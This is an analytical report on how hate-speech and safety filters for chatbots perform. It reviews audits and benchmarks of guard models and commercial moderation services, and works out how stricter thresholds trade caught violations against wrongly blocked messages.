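The closest comparison is in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It tested whether models could recognise which texts were biased against a group, using 46,781 English texts from twelve older collections, some of stereotypes and some of hate speech. One of the models, Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3, received a written policy and ten similar examples with each text. Its F1 was 90% on HateXplain, the collection of hateful and offensive posts mentioned earlier, but 50% on CrowS-Pairs and 36% on StereoSet, two collections of stereotypes.

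F1 is hard to compare between collections that contain different shares of biased texts. But three of the collections contributed only biased texts, so a model couldn't wrongly flag anything in them. F1 then depends only on R, the share of texts the model catches:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

Llama Guard 3's published scores imply that it caught about 34% of the stereotypes in CrowS-Pairs. It caught 68% of the texts in ImplicitHate, a collection of implicit hate, and 67% of those in SBIC, which contains posts with offensive implications. It therefore missed stereotypes about twice as often as implicit hate.

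Some of these misses may reflect Meta's policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, quote Meta's definition of hate for Llama Guard 3, which covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of sensitive personal characteristics. "People from X are unreliable" might not meet that definition. The researchers gave the model a broader policy, but it may still have applied the policy it learned in training.

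A larger general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 70B, caught about 91% of the CrowS-Pairs stereotypes with the same kind of help. But across all twelve collections it flagged 56% of the unbiased texts, compared with 19% for Llama Guard 3. An operator who switched from Llama Guard 3 to Llama 3.1 70B would catch many more generalisations but also wrongly block many more harmless messages.

### The audit of five commercial services

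For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), the largest audit of commercial filters, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. They used two collections of mainly explicit hate, Civil Comments and HateXplain, and two of mainly implicit hate, SBIC and ToxiGen. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written sentences without slurs. The table compares four of the services on one collection of each kind.

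| Service | Misses, explicit (Civil Comments) | Misses, implicit (ToxiGen) | False blocks, explicit (Civil Comments) | False blocks, implicit (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 51.9% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 35.5% | 58.4% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28.1% | 63.9% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 1.2% |

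All four missed far more of the implicit hate. Perspective rarely flagged a harmless text in either collection, but it missed three quarters of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen. Google's service missed almost nothing in Civil Comments because it flagged most of the comments, including 58.4% of the harmless ones.

The table omits the fifth service, OpenAI's, because its published ToxiGen figures contradict each other. Half of the sentences are hateful, so accuracy should equal 100% minus the average of the two error rates. That gives about 81% for OpenAI, but the published accuracy is 70.3%. The service shows the same weakness on the other collections, missing 8.9% of the hateful texts in HateXplain and 53.4% of those in SBIC.

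Implicit hate includes attacks as well as discriminatory generalisations. For example, one ToxiGen sentence claims that the amount of melanin in a person's skin determines their worth. It contains no slur and names no group, but it is an attack because it declares people inferior. The audit therefore shows that filters miss both when the wording is indirect.

Comments in Civil Comments also average 48 words, which gives a classifier more evidence than a single sentence does. Jigsaw, the Google company behind Perspective, published Civil Comments, so Perspective may have had an advantage on it. The labels aren't always right, either. Two of the researchers reviewed 1,086 misses by hand and judged that 7% to 12% of each service's misses were not hateful.

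A lower blocking threshold would have caught some of the hateful sentences that Perspective missed. When one hateful and one harmless ToxiGen sentence are picked at random, Perspective scores the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. Many hateful sentences therefore scored higher than harmless ones but still too low to be blocked.

The services have changed since 2024. Jigsaw is closing Perspective, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) draws lessons from its end. OpenAI has introduced a newer model, omni-moderation. The Amazon, Google and Microsoft services in the audit are separate from the Bedrock, Gemini and Foundry filters described in the previous section. An operator therefore can't use the audit's error rates to judge how the "medium" setting performs on those platforms today, but can use them to choose which kinds of text to test.

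### Varying the quantifier and the incitement

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, designed an experiment that could test the distinction between generalisations and attacks directly. They built 958,500 hateful sentences from interchangeable parts:

- the word "all" or "some"
- one of 125 groups
- a hateful phrase, such as "are criminals"
- an optional ending that incites people against the group

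Twenty-five endings were weak, such as "and we can't let them continue unchecked", 25 were strong, such as "and they need to be wiped out", and another 20 were specific calls to action. Comparing each filter's scores for otherwise identical sentences with and without these endings would show how strongly it reacts to incitement. Comparing sentences that differ only in using "all" or "some" would show how strongly it reacts to the quantifier.

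But Fasching and Lelkes don't report either comparison. They average all the versions together for each system and each group. According to *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, a summary from the Annenberg School for Communication at their own university, the researchers are still investigating the effect of incitement.

The averages are also weak evidence about plain generalisations. Each statement appeared with 70 different endings and once without any, so only about 1.4% of the sentences had no incitement. Even those aren't all generalisations, because some compare people to animals or tell them to go back to where they came from.

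The experiment does show how much the systems differ. It tested Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral AI, and four general-purpose language models. Their average scores for the same hateful sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral AI's service. The table shows the averages for a religious group and a political one.

| System | Sentences about "Christians" | Sentences about "woke people" |
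|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI's moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 |

OpenAI's service scored the two groups very differently, which would make sense under a hate policy that protects religion but not political views. Mistral AI's service scored them almost the same. An operator who wants the filter to ignore insults between political camps would therefore get different results from the two services.

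The scores somewhat exaggerate the disagreement because the systems use different thresholds. Fasching and Lelkes estimate that Mistral AI's service flags texts that score above about 0.63, and OpenAI's flags those above about 0.40. At a score of 0.5, OpenAI's service would therefore flag a text and Mistral AI's would not.

The wording of the instructions doesn't explain why verdicts differ between models. Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on the four general-purpose models, using 1,000 sentences. Each model's verdicts hardly changed from prompt to prompt (agreement was above 0.9, where 1 is perfect), but verdicts still differed between models.

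Newer guard models disagree too. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three of them on the same sentences. Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.60, but Llama Guard's agreement with either was only 0.30 to 0.34. Part of the gap comes from differences in what the models count as harmful, since Llama Guard often flagged sentences for privacy or intellectual property.

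### Swearing as a misleading cue

A swear word can raise a score sharply, as it did in IBM's example sentences. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models mistake profanity for hate. They sorted texts by whether each was hateful and whether it contained profanity, then hid the swear words in some and added swear words to others.

Hiding the swear words made every system miss more of the hateful texts, and Perspective's results worsened the most. Adding a swear word to a harmless sentence caused many more false alarms, especially from the larger general-purpose models. Llama Guard 3 was the least affected overall, so training for moderation seems to help. Some of the extra misses may be correct, because an insult can stop being hateful once its key word is hidden.

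The effect was also clear on a second collection, with texts in Russian, Ukrainian and Afrikaans. The table shows the average share of texts each system classified correctly.

| Kind of text | Perspective | Llama Guard 3 | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, with profanity | 60% | 80% | 96% |
| Hateful, without profanity | 13% | 58% | 77% |
| Harmless, with profanity | 95% | 77% | 83% |

Gemma 3, an openly available model from Google, did best on both kinds of hateful text. It still missed nearly a quarter of the hateful texts without profanity, the kind most like a politely phrased generalisation.

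Classifiers show the same confusion on real posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* examined the 0.5% of tweets that classifiers scored as most hateful. On average, 38% of these were merely offensive, meaning they used profane or aggressive language but didn't target a protected group. A high score is weak evidence of an attack on a group. The paper concludes that fully automatic moderation would either remove a lot of acceptable content or miss a substantial share of the hate.

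### Identity words

Filters also react to the names of groups. Hartmann and colleagues tested this by swapping one word at a time. They took a sentence about a marginalised group and replaced the group's name with that of a dominant one, for example "gay" with "straight". The rest of the sentence stayed the same. They then calculated:

difference = score with the dominant group − score with the marginalised group

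Suppose "My neighbour is straight" scores 0.30 and "My neighbour is gay" scores 0.54. A threshold of 0.5 blocks only the second sentence. These scores are invented, but their difference, −0.24, is the average the researchers report for "gay". For the broader label "LGBTQ+", the average was only −0.05.

The test used 25,738 pairs of simple template sentences and 9,190 pairs from HateXplain. Sentences about LGBTQ people had the most negative differences in every sample and on every service. Amazon's service also gave clearly higher scores to harmless sentences about Muslims and Jews. Words for Latin American people usually scored slightly lower than words for white people. OpenAI's service was the least biased overall.

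Training data probably explains much of this. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained one of the test's neutral group names were labelled hateful. A classifier trained on such data can do well by treating the name itself as a sign of hate, but it will then make mistakes on ordinary questions about the group.

The audit's worst result was for Google's service on ToxiGen, where it marked 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people as toxic. Only half of the sentences were hateful, so at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones were false alarms. A museum chatbot using this service would have blocked most questions about Jewish history. The word "Jewish" may not be the only cause, because related words can have the same effect. The researchers suspect this for sentences about Muslims, which often triggered false alarms in Google's service even though the word swap showed no large bias.

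### Groups whose abuse filters miss

Other groups suffer more from missed hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues found that most services often missed hate against disabled people. Hate against Asian and Latin American people also got through more often, especially on Microsoft's service. The researchers suggest that training data contains too few examples of abuse against these groups. The word-swap results support this explanation for Latin American people, since a filter trained on few examples of hate against them would not learn to associate their names with hate.

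Majumdar and colleagues found that models were consistently worse at detecting bias about nationality and physical appearance than about other traits. This matters for "people from X are unreliable", which is usually a claim about nationality. Texts aimed at two traits at once were also difficult. One specially trained model, RoBERTa-large, had a miss rate up to 44 percentage points higher for texts about both gender and sexual orientation than for texts about only one.

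A filter can also recognise an insult against one group and miss it against another. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, attribute this to which insults and groups appear together in the training data. For example, people often compare immigrants to parasites but seldom say this about women, so a model may learn to recognise the insult only when it is aimed at a group it usually appears with.

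To test this, they trained a model to find threats in real posts, then tried it on artificial posts that paired every group with every kind of insult or threat equally often. Its F1 score fell from 74% on the real posts to 57% on the artificial ones. A model trained on the artificial posts scored 76% on similar posts and 73% on the real ones. A filter trained only on common stereotypes could similarly miss a new one about a small nationality.

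The group averages from Fasching and Lelkes match this pattern only loosely. Across all seven systems, scores for hateful sentences averaged 0.822 for sexual orientation, 0.786 for race, 0.769 for gender, 0.576 for social class and 0.557 for education. Hate policies often don't cover class or education, so the lower scores there may be correct. Slurs also distort the comparison, because they seem to make up five of the eight labels for sexual orientation.

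### Counterspeech and reclaimed slurs

A filter that relies on a group's name and a negative word will block counterspeech along with the generalisation it opposes. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 928 false alarms by hand and found that counterspeech accounted for 6% to 9% of those on each service. Neutral sentences that only named a group accounted for 6% to 27%, and other descriptive statements for 9% to 35%.

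These percentages don't show how often a filter blocks counterspeech. If a collection contains little counterspeech, a filter could block every example and counterspeech would still be a small share of its errors. To measure that rate, an operator would need a test set of only counterspeech and reports such as "My manager said people from X are unreliable. How do I complain?"

Members of a group sometimes use a slur against them in a friendly or proud way, which linguists call reclaiming it. Chance and Chang tested eight models and Perspective on 300 social media posts containing slurs against Black people, gay men or women. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post, and by majority vote about 59% of the uses were reclaimed. The models' agreement with these majority judgements, corrected for chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is no better than guessing.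 Agreement was lowest for the slur against Black people.

WildGuard, one of the guard models, flagged every reclaimed use. The test was harsh, because WildGuard was built to judge requests to chatbots and the posts weren't requests. The community members also had an advantage, because the researchers told them to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a filter that sees one message usually can't know. Still, blocking a user's everyday language does them the same harm whatever caused the error.

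Changing the written policy helped only a little. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, that reclaimed language was allowed, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for abusive ones. F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the model became more likely to miss real abuse.

Filters also differ in whether a slur alone is enough for a block. Fasching and Lelkes tested sentences that praised a group but used a slur to name it. For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these sentences from 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's service scored them from 0.018 to 0.142. The stricter approach catches insults phrased as praise that the more lenient one lets through, but it also blocks more reclaimed uses.

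### Dialects and languages other than English

Dialect can also cause false blocks. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which hate labels were more strongly associated with features of African American English than with features of white speakers' English. In their own review, dialect explained 1% to 7% of each service's false alarms. Black users may therefore face false blocks when they name their group, use slurs they have reclaimed or write the way they speak.

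There is less evidence on other languages, but it suggests that filters often miss hate speech in them. In the study by Ye and colleagues, Perspective caught only 1% of the Ukrainian texts that expressed hatred of Russian speakers without profanity, and Llama Guard 3 caught 50%. People also found these texts difficult, but any two annotators agreed on 82% of them. Without matching English texts, we can't tell how much of the problem was due to the language and how much to the indirect wording.

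*From Triage to Impact* (2026) tested language models on Persian hate speech. Every model caught less than 61% of the hateful texts about activists in human rights, the media and universities, and every openly available model caught less than half. Many hate-speech policies don't protect activists as a group, so a filter could miss these texts even if it handled Persian perfectly.

Language also affects how the chatbot's model responds. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, sent sensitive questions in 13 languages to 15 models and collected more than 700,000 answers. The models gave evasive or partial answers 14.3% of the time in German and 24.9% of the time in Zulu. The models themselves produced these answers, so a more lenient filter setting wouldn't give Zulu speakers fuller ones.

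### The best case for current models

Filters can learn to recognise stereotypes if their training includes enough examples. Majumdar and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v2-XL, a fairly small encoder, on part of their collection and tested it on the rest. It missed 4.7% of the biased texts overall. Judging by its F1 score on CrowS-Pairs, it caught about 95% of the stereotypes there, compared with about 34% for Llama Guard 3. An even smaller model, RoBERTa-base, was almost as good and took 13 milliseconds per text.

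These models were trained on texts from the same collections as the test texts. The researchers removed near-copies, but a real chatbot would receive less familiar sentences. DeBERTa-v2-XL also flagged 22.5% of the unbiased texts. If 100 of 10,000 messages broke the policy, as in the earlier invented example, it would catch about 95 of them and wrongly block about 2,200 others at that rate. A shop's chatbot would probably block fewer messages wrongly, because the unbiased texts often mention groups and few questions about parcels do.

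A few examples in the prompt can also help a model that hasn't been retrained. When Ye and colleagues added examples to the prompt, Qwen 3 8B caught 85% of hateful texts without profanity, up from 64%. But its accuracy on harmless texts with profanity fell from 88% to 72%, so the operator would catch more veiled hate and wrongly flag more harmless messages from customers who swear.

Another method uses what a guard model has already learned, without further training. *HatePrototypes* (2025) compares the model's internal representation of a text with typical representations of hateful and harmless texts, then picks the closer match. This raised the score of BLOOMz-Guard, a small guard model, from 49.5 to 60.9 on a collection of implicit hate, which still leaves many errors.

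Models may do better when given narrower questions. MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich, summarises a 2026 study that used the ratings collected by Kennedy and colleagues. Language models largely agreed with people on whether a comment insulted, humiliated or attacked someone. Their ratings for respect, sentiment and hate speech overall ran opposite to people's, possibly in part because the models misread the answer scales. A statistical combination of the models' separate answers explained up to 71% of the variation in people's hate scores and worked better than asking for a single verdict.

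Current models also make few errors on friendly sentences. When Fasching and Lelkes tested positive, slur-free sentences about groups, most systems gave them average hate scores below 0.02. Mistral AI's service and Perspective averaged about 0.1, still well below a typical threshold. Most filters should therefore accept a customer's message that people from X are wonderful. Messages that combine a group's name with something negative for a legitimate reason, such as a complaint about discrimination, are harder to classify.

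## How do the errors change as the setting gets stricter?

A stricter setting catches more violations but also blocks more acceptable messages, and each further step usually blocks more acceptable messages for every additional violation it catches. A lenient setting blocks only the texts with the highest scores, where violations are concentrated. Lowering the threshold also blocks texts that the classifier scored as less hateful, and acceptable messages are far more common among those.

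### An invented example

Suppose a shop's chatbot receives 100,000 messages. Of these, 100 are attacks on groups, 400 are discriminatory generalisations and 99,500 are neither. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Lenient | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked (of 100) | 85 | 92 | 95 |
| Generalisations blocked (of 400) | 80 | 220 | 320 |
| Other messages blocked (of 99,500) | 199 | 995 | 3,980 |
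| All messages blocked | 364 | 1,307 | 4,395 |
| Precision if the policy bans both kinds | 45% | 24% | 9% |
| Precision if the policy bans attacks only | 23% | 7% | 2% |

If the policy bans both discriminatory generalisations and attacks, moving from the lenient to the medium setting catches 147 more violations and adds 796 false blocks, or about 5 for each additional violation caught. Moving from medium to strict catches another 103 violations and adds 2,985 false blocks, or about 29 for each. In total, the strict setting catches 240 more generalisations than the lenient one, but only 10 more attacks.

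The false-positive rate is 0.2% at the lenient setting, 1% at medium and 4% at strict. Customers send several messages, so their chance of at least one false block is higher. For a customer who sends ten acceptable messages, it is 2%, 10% and 34% at the three settings if the errors are independent. In practice they aren't, because filters make more mistakes about some groups than others, so some customers would be wrongly blocked repeatedly and others never.

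If a guard model's confidence scores were perfectly calibrated, an operator could calculate from the threshold how many false blocks a slightly stricter setting would add for each extra violation caught. Among texts that score p, a share p would be violations, so blocking them would produce (1 − p) / p false blocks for each violation caught. This ratio is 1 at a score of 0.5, 9 at 0.1 and about 32 at 0.03. Guard models are rarely calibrated well enough for this calculation.

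If the policy bans only attacks, the filter blocks the same messages, but the generalisations among them become false blocks. Moving from lenient to medium then catches 7 more attacks and adds 936 false blocks, or about 134 per extra attack caught. Moving from medium to strict adds about 1,028 false blocks per extra attack caught. An operator who allows generalisations would gain very little from the strict setting in this example. The gain could be larger with a real filter that gives veiled attacks low scores, since a stricter threshold would then catch more of them.

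### How common are violations?

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If b is the base rate, R the share of violations the filter catches and F its false-positive rate, then:

precision = b × R / (b × R + (1 − b) × F)

At the medium setting in the example, R is 62.4% and F is 1%, so a base rate of 0.5% gives a precision of 24%. The same filter's precision would be 77% if violations were ten times as common and 3% if they were ten times as rare. A setting that works well on a forum full of political arguments could therefore be wrong about nearly everything it blocks in a shop's chatbot, even with identical error rates.

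Published rates for chatbots cover toxic content of every kind. Yan and colleagues report that 2.9% of user messages were flagged, and compare this with two older collections checked by OpenAI's filter. The filter flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, which has a million ChatGPT conversations, and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. It flagged 5.18% and 4.12% of the chatbots' replies, respectively. The LMSYS figures are the least certain, because *WildChat* (2024) took them from a random sample of only 1,000 examples.

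The rate can also change over time within one service. In WildChat, the filters flagged a larger share of the chatbot's replies than of users' messages in April and May 2023, and the share of flagged replies then fell steadily. Yan and colleagues found that on every platform they measured, conversations with more toxic users also had more toxic replies. An operator with an unusually hostile audience can therefore expect more violations in the replies too.

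A filter's own flags can greatly overstate the base rate. At the strict setting in the invented example, the filter flags 4.4% of messages although only 0.5% are violations. An operator who knows both error rates can correct for this:

base rate = (share flagged − F) / (R − F)

If the filter behind the 2.9% caught 70% of toxic messages and had a false-positive rate of 1%, the true share of toxic messages would be about 2.8%. With a false-positive rate of 2.5%, it would be only 0.6%. Small errors in the false-positive rate matter because nearly all messages are acceptable. No published study seems to measure hateful messages alone in ordinary chatbot traffic.

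### Why test scores can favour the wrong setting

Researchers usually test filters on collections with many violations, since a random sample of real messages would contain too few. This affects F1, the usual summary score. The table applies the error rates from the invented example to two collections, keeping the same mix of attacks and generalisations:

| Share of violations | F1, lenient | F1, medium | F1, strict |
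|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in many test sets | 50% | 76% | 89% |
| 0.5%, as in the shop | 38% | 35% | 17% |

The strict setting clearly performs best on the test set but worst in the shop, so an operator who picks the setting with the highest F1 on a balanced test set will tend to choose one too strict for ordinary traffic. F1 also gives false blocks and misses equal weight, but the operator may think one is worse than the other.

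### FlexBench

The most direct test of changing strictness is FlexBench, which Ding and colleagues built to evaluate FlexGuard and other filters. It contains 2,000 user prompts and 2,000 chatbot replies covering seven kinds of harm. A language model proposed a severity tier for each item, and people checked and corrected the labels in two rounds. Half of the items are benign, and the rest are split evenly among the low, moderate, high and extreme tiers.

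The strict policy counts everything above benign as a violation. The moderate policy also allows the low tier, and the loose policy allows the moderate tier as well. The researchers used a separate set of 400 items to choose the best threshold for each filter under each policy. These are some of the F1 scores for prompts, with a filter that simply blocks everything added for comparison:

| Filter | Strict policy | Moderate policy | Loose policy |
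|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, tuned thresholds | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode | 82.6 | 71.4 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose mode | 58.0 | 64.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, tuned thresholds | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| Blocks everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

Qwen3Guard's tuned score drops by 16 points from the strict policy to the loose one (the 19.2% fall mentioned earlier). Part of the drop comes from the share of violations, which falls from 50% to 37.5% and then to 25%. Even a filter that blocks everything scores lower as this share falls. It catches every violation, so its F1 is 2b / (1 + b), where b is the share of violations, and its score falls from 66.7 under the strict policy to 40.0 under the loose one.

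The same thing happens to useful filters. A filter that catches 83% of violations and wrongly blocks 17% of acceptable prompts under both policies would have an F1 of 83 under the strict policy and 71 under the loose one, so about three quarters of Qwen3Guard's drop could occur without the filter getting any worse. A filter that catches 90% and wrongly blocks 27% would also score 83 under the strict policy, but only 66 under the loose one, which would account for the whole drop. Ding and colleagues don't publish the two error rates separately, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

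Comparing two filters under the same policy avoids this problem because both are tested on the same items. FlexGuard's 11-point lead over Qwen3Guard under the loose policy is therefore more informative than either filter's drop. But FlexGuard had an advantage, because the same scoring instructions were used for both its training labels and the first draft of the test labels. Qwen3Guard was trained on a different policy, and only its threshold could be adjusted.

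The replies provide better evidence that filters struggle with mild violations. Qwen3Guard's tuned F1 on replies was 69.2 under the strict policy and 81.2 under the moderate one. The strict policy counts more replies as violations, which should have raised its score, so the filter must have had trouble with the low tier. *BingoGuard* also found, on 988 replies with expert severity labels, that the probability guard models gave to "unsafe" was only weakly related to severity, and that current models did poorly on the milder violations.

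### Problems with the tuning and the instructions

Some tuned filters in FlexBench seem to block everything. On prompts under the strict policy, tuning raises Llama Guard 3's score from 48.3 to exactly 66.7, which a threshold that blocks every prompt would also achieve. Such a threshold would be useless to an operator. In the invented shop, it would give an F1 of about 1%.

Tuning clearly hurt WildGuard. Its score on replies under the moderate policy fell from 77.5 with its normal verdicts to 54.5 with the tuned threshold, again exactly the score for blocking everything. The poor result reflects a bad choice of threshold more than a weakness of the model. For Qwen3Guard on replies, the loose mode scored slightly better than tuning under all three policies, including the strict one. A small tuning set can therefore make a filter worse, even when it contains the same mix of violations as the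 test.

Another problem affects the general-purpose models, such as GPT-5, which received written instructions instead of thresholds. The printed instructions for prompts are identical under the strict and moderate policies, and those for replies are identical under the moderate and loose policies. If the researchers used the printed versions, nothing in GPT-5's instructions indicated that the policy had changed in those cases. Its F1 on prompts still rose from 71.0 to 77.6 between strict and moderate, but the difference in labels between the two policies could alone explain the rise.

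The instructions are also better suited to dangerous requests than to hate speech. They require the model to refuse text that provides "actionable" guidance and to allow refusals, general education and harmless content. "People from X are unreliable" is neither guidance nor harmless content, so the strict version doesn't specify how to handle it. The loose version covers "drive them all out" because it requires the model to refuse explicit calls to action.

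FlexBench provides little evidence about hate in particular. Only 282 of the 2,000 prompts and 211 of the 2,000 replies are about hate, harassment or discrimination, and no separate scores are published for them. If the 282 prompts are spread evenly over the four tiers above benign, each tier has about 70, and a catch rate measured on 70 prompts could be off by around 12 percentage points either way. The benign items have no topic label, so the published counts don't show how often each filter blocked harmless prompts about groups.

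### Qwen3Guard's two modes

Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes differ only in whether they block texts labelled "controversial". Qwen Team tested both modes on older collections of prompts, each with its own policy. These are the F1 scores of the largest version:

| Collection | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
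| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| RTP-LX (English prompts) | 92.1 | 74.8 |

The strict and loose modes perform about equally well overall, averaging 86.2 and 86.3 across the seven English collections in Qwen Team's main comparison, which include the first four in the table. The published average is higher, at 90.0, because it uses the better mode for each collection, a choice that requires knowing the labels in advance.

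Qwen Team attributes the differences to policy, because the people who labelled Aegis were stricter than those who labelled OpenAI's set. But different shares of harmful requests in the two sets could also reverse the ranking. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026), which presents a filter from the AI company Reflection, includes independent tests of Qwen3Guard that can be used to estimate this effect. On 3,195 user requests, the strict mode blocked 29.3% of the safe ones and the loose mode 5.9%. The published F1 scores of 78.4 and 64.0 imply that the strict mode caught about 86% of the harmful requests and the loose mode about 50%.

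At those error rates, the loose mode has the higher F1 when fewer than about 21% of prompts are harmful, and the strict mode does above that. The share is about 7% in ToxicChat and 54% in Aegis 2.0, so this difference alone could explain why different modes score higher on them. It can't easily explain the result on OpenAI's set, where 31% of prompts are harmful and the loose mode still scores more than 12 points higher, probably in part because the labellers followed a more permissive policy. An operator using such a table therefore needs to know both what the labellers counted as a violation and what share of the prompts were violations.

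The labels differ less for replies than for prompts. The two modes scored within 2 points of each other on six of the seven English collections of replies. Qwen Team suggests that some test makers allow a doubtful prompt because the chatbot may still answer it safely, while others want to block it before it reaches the chatbot.

A stricter setting also seems to cause fewer false blocks in replies than in requests. In the tests by Ovalle and colleagues, switching from loose to strict raised the share of harmful requests caught by 36 percentage points and the share of safe requests blocked by 23. For replies, the increases were about 21 and 5 points. If harmful messages were equally common among requests and replies, each extra violation caught would bring about a third as many false blocks in replies as in requests. These figures cover 14 kinds of harm, and the test deliberately includes harmless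 requests that look suspicious, so the false-positive rates for a shop's chatbot should be much lower.

### Settings with sudden jumps

With some filters, errors change in jumps, unlike the gradual change in the invented example. Ovalle and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it blocked at most 5% of safe requests, then relaxed the limit to 10%. The share of harmful requests caught by their own filter rose from 78.6% to 88.6%. The share caught by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that reasons before its verdict, rose from 46.6% to 87.3%.

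The cause is the overconfidence described earlier, which pushes most scores close to 0 or 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model with 99.8% of its scores near 0 or 1. When the researchers allowed it to block only 1% of acceptable content, it caught about a tenth as many violations as before. With such a filter, an operator who makes the setting slightly more lenient could lose most of the protection.

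Stricter settings also add many false blocks when a filter gives gradual scores. When the Reflection filter's false-block rate rose from 5% to 10%, it caught another 10% of the harmful requests. If it had the same rates in the invented shop, with 500 violations in 100,000 messages, the stricter setting would catch 50 more violations and wrongly block 4,975 more messages, about 100 for each extra violation caught.

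### Results for hate alone

Ovalle and colleagues also report catch rates by topic. When limited to wrongly blocking 5% of safe items, their filter caught 85.0% of hateful or harassing requests and 94.9% of such replies. The best results from other models were 78.8% and 81.4%. These rates are based on just 113 requests and 59 replies. The 5% limit applies to safe items on all topics combined, so a filter could meet it and still block far more than 5% of harmless questions about, say, Jewish history.

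*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating generalisations from attacks. It describes a filter used by Singapore's government that has two levels of hate. The lower level covers stereotypes, "derogatory generalisations" such as "people from X are unreliable", insults and dehumanising remarks. The higher level covers texts that call for or justify action or violence against a group, such as "drive them all out". The separation is incomplete because dehumanisation, which is an attack, is grouped with the generalisations.

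The researchers compared several filters at both levels on RabakBench, a collection of texts in Singapore's languages. Amazon's Bedrock filter had an F1 of 71.2 for the lower level and 39.1 for the higher one, while Microsoft's had 24.5 and 61.2. Amazon's filter has only one label for hate, which the researchers counted as a prediction of both levels. Every generalisation it correctly flagged could therefore count as a mistake at the higher level, so its low score there doesn't show that it misses most calls for violence. Microsoft's higher score at the higher level might reflect its filter's severity levels, but the researchers don't explain the difference.

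The test items also make the scores hard to apply to a shop. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *Lost in Localization* that 76.6% of RabakBench is unsafe. They created about a fifth of the original examples by searching for texts that fooled existing filters, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. They ran each filter at a single setting, so the comparison can't show what happens when an operator makes a filter stricter.

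*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited AutoMod, the automatic chat filter on the streaming site Twitch, using posts that several people had rated for offensiveness. Instead of changing the filter, the researchers varied how offensive a post had to be to count as hateful. AutoMod caught a smaller share of hateful posts when they included subtler ones. It produced few false blocks overall, and in the collection where most of them occurred, nearly 73% of the false blocks contained profanity. Counting generalisations as violations could similarly make a filter look worse without any change in what it blocks.

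Neither vendors nor outside researchers seem to have published error rates for hate alone at each level of a current commercial filter. If the product has a record-only option, an operator can measure how many more harmless messages a stricter level would flag by labelling a random sample of the messages that only that level would flag. This avoids reading thousands of random messages, of which perhaps one in 200 would be a violation. In the invented example, a sample of 200 messages flagged at strict but not at medium would include about 7 violations, nearly all of them generalisations, and 193 harmless messages.

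## When should a chatbot operator choose a stricter setting?

A stricter setting is worth choosing when the hateful messages it would stop would do more harm than blocking some acceptable messages by mistake. This is most likely where a single hateful message does far more harm than a wrongly blocked one, as in a school's homework assistant. It is less likely on a helpline for people who have suffered discrimination, because callers can hardly explain the problem without repeating the abuse.

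### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a message breaks the policy. Blocking the message is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and letting it through is a mistake with probability p. Blocking is the cheaper choice on average when

(1 − p) × cost of a false block ≤ p × cost of a miss

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p ≥ cost of a false block / (cost of a false block + cost of a miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule and points out that the costs can be something other than money, such as wasted time. The rule can also favour acting on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because fraud would be so expensive.

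If a miss is 5 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 1/6, or about 0.17. If it is 29 times as bad, the threshold is 1/30, or about 0.033, and the operator should block a message even when there is a 29 in 30 chance that it is acceptable. An operator who thinks false blocks do no harm gets a threshold of 0 and has to block everything, so nobody can apply "zero tolerance" literally.

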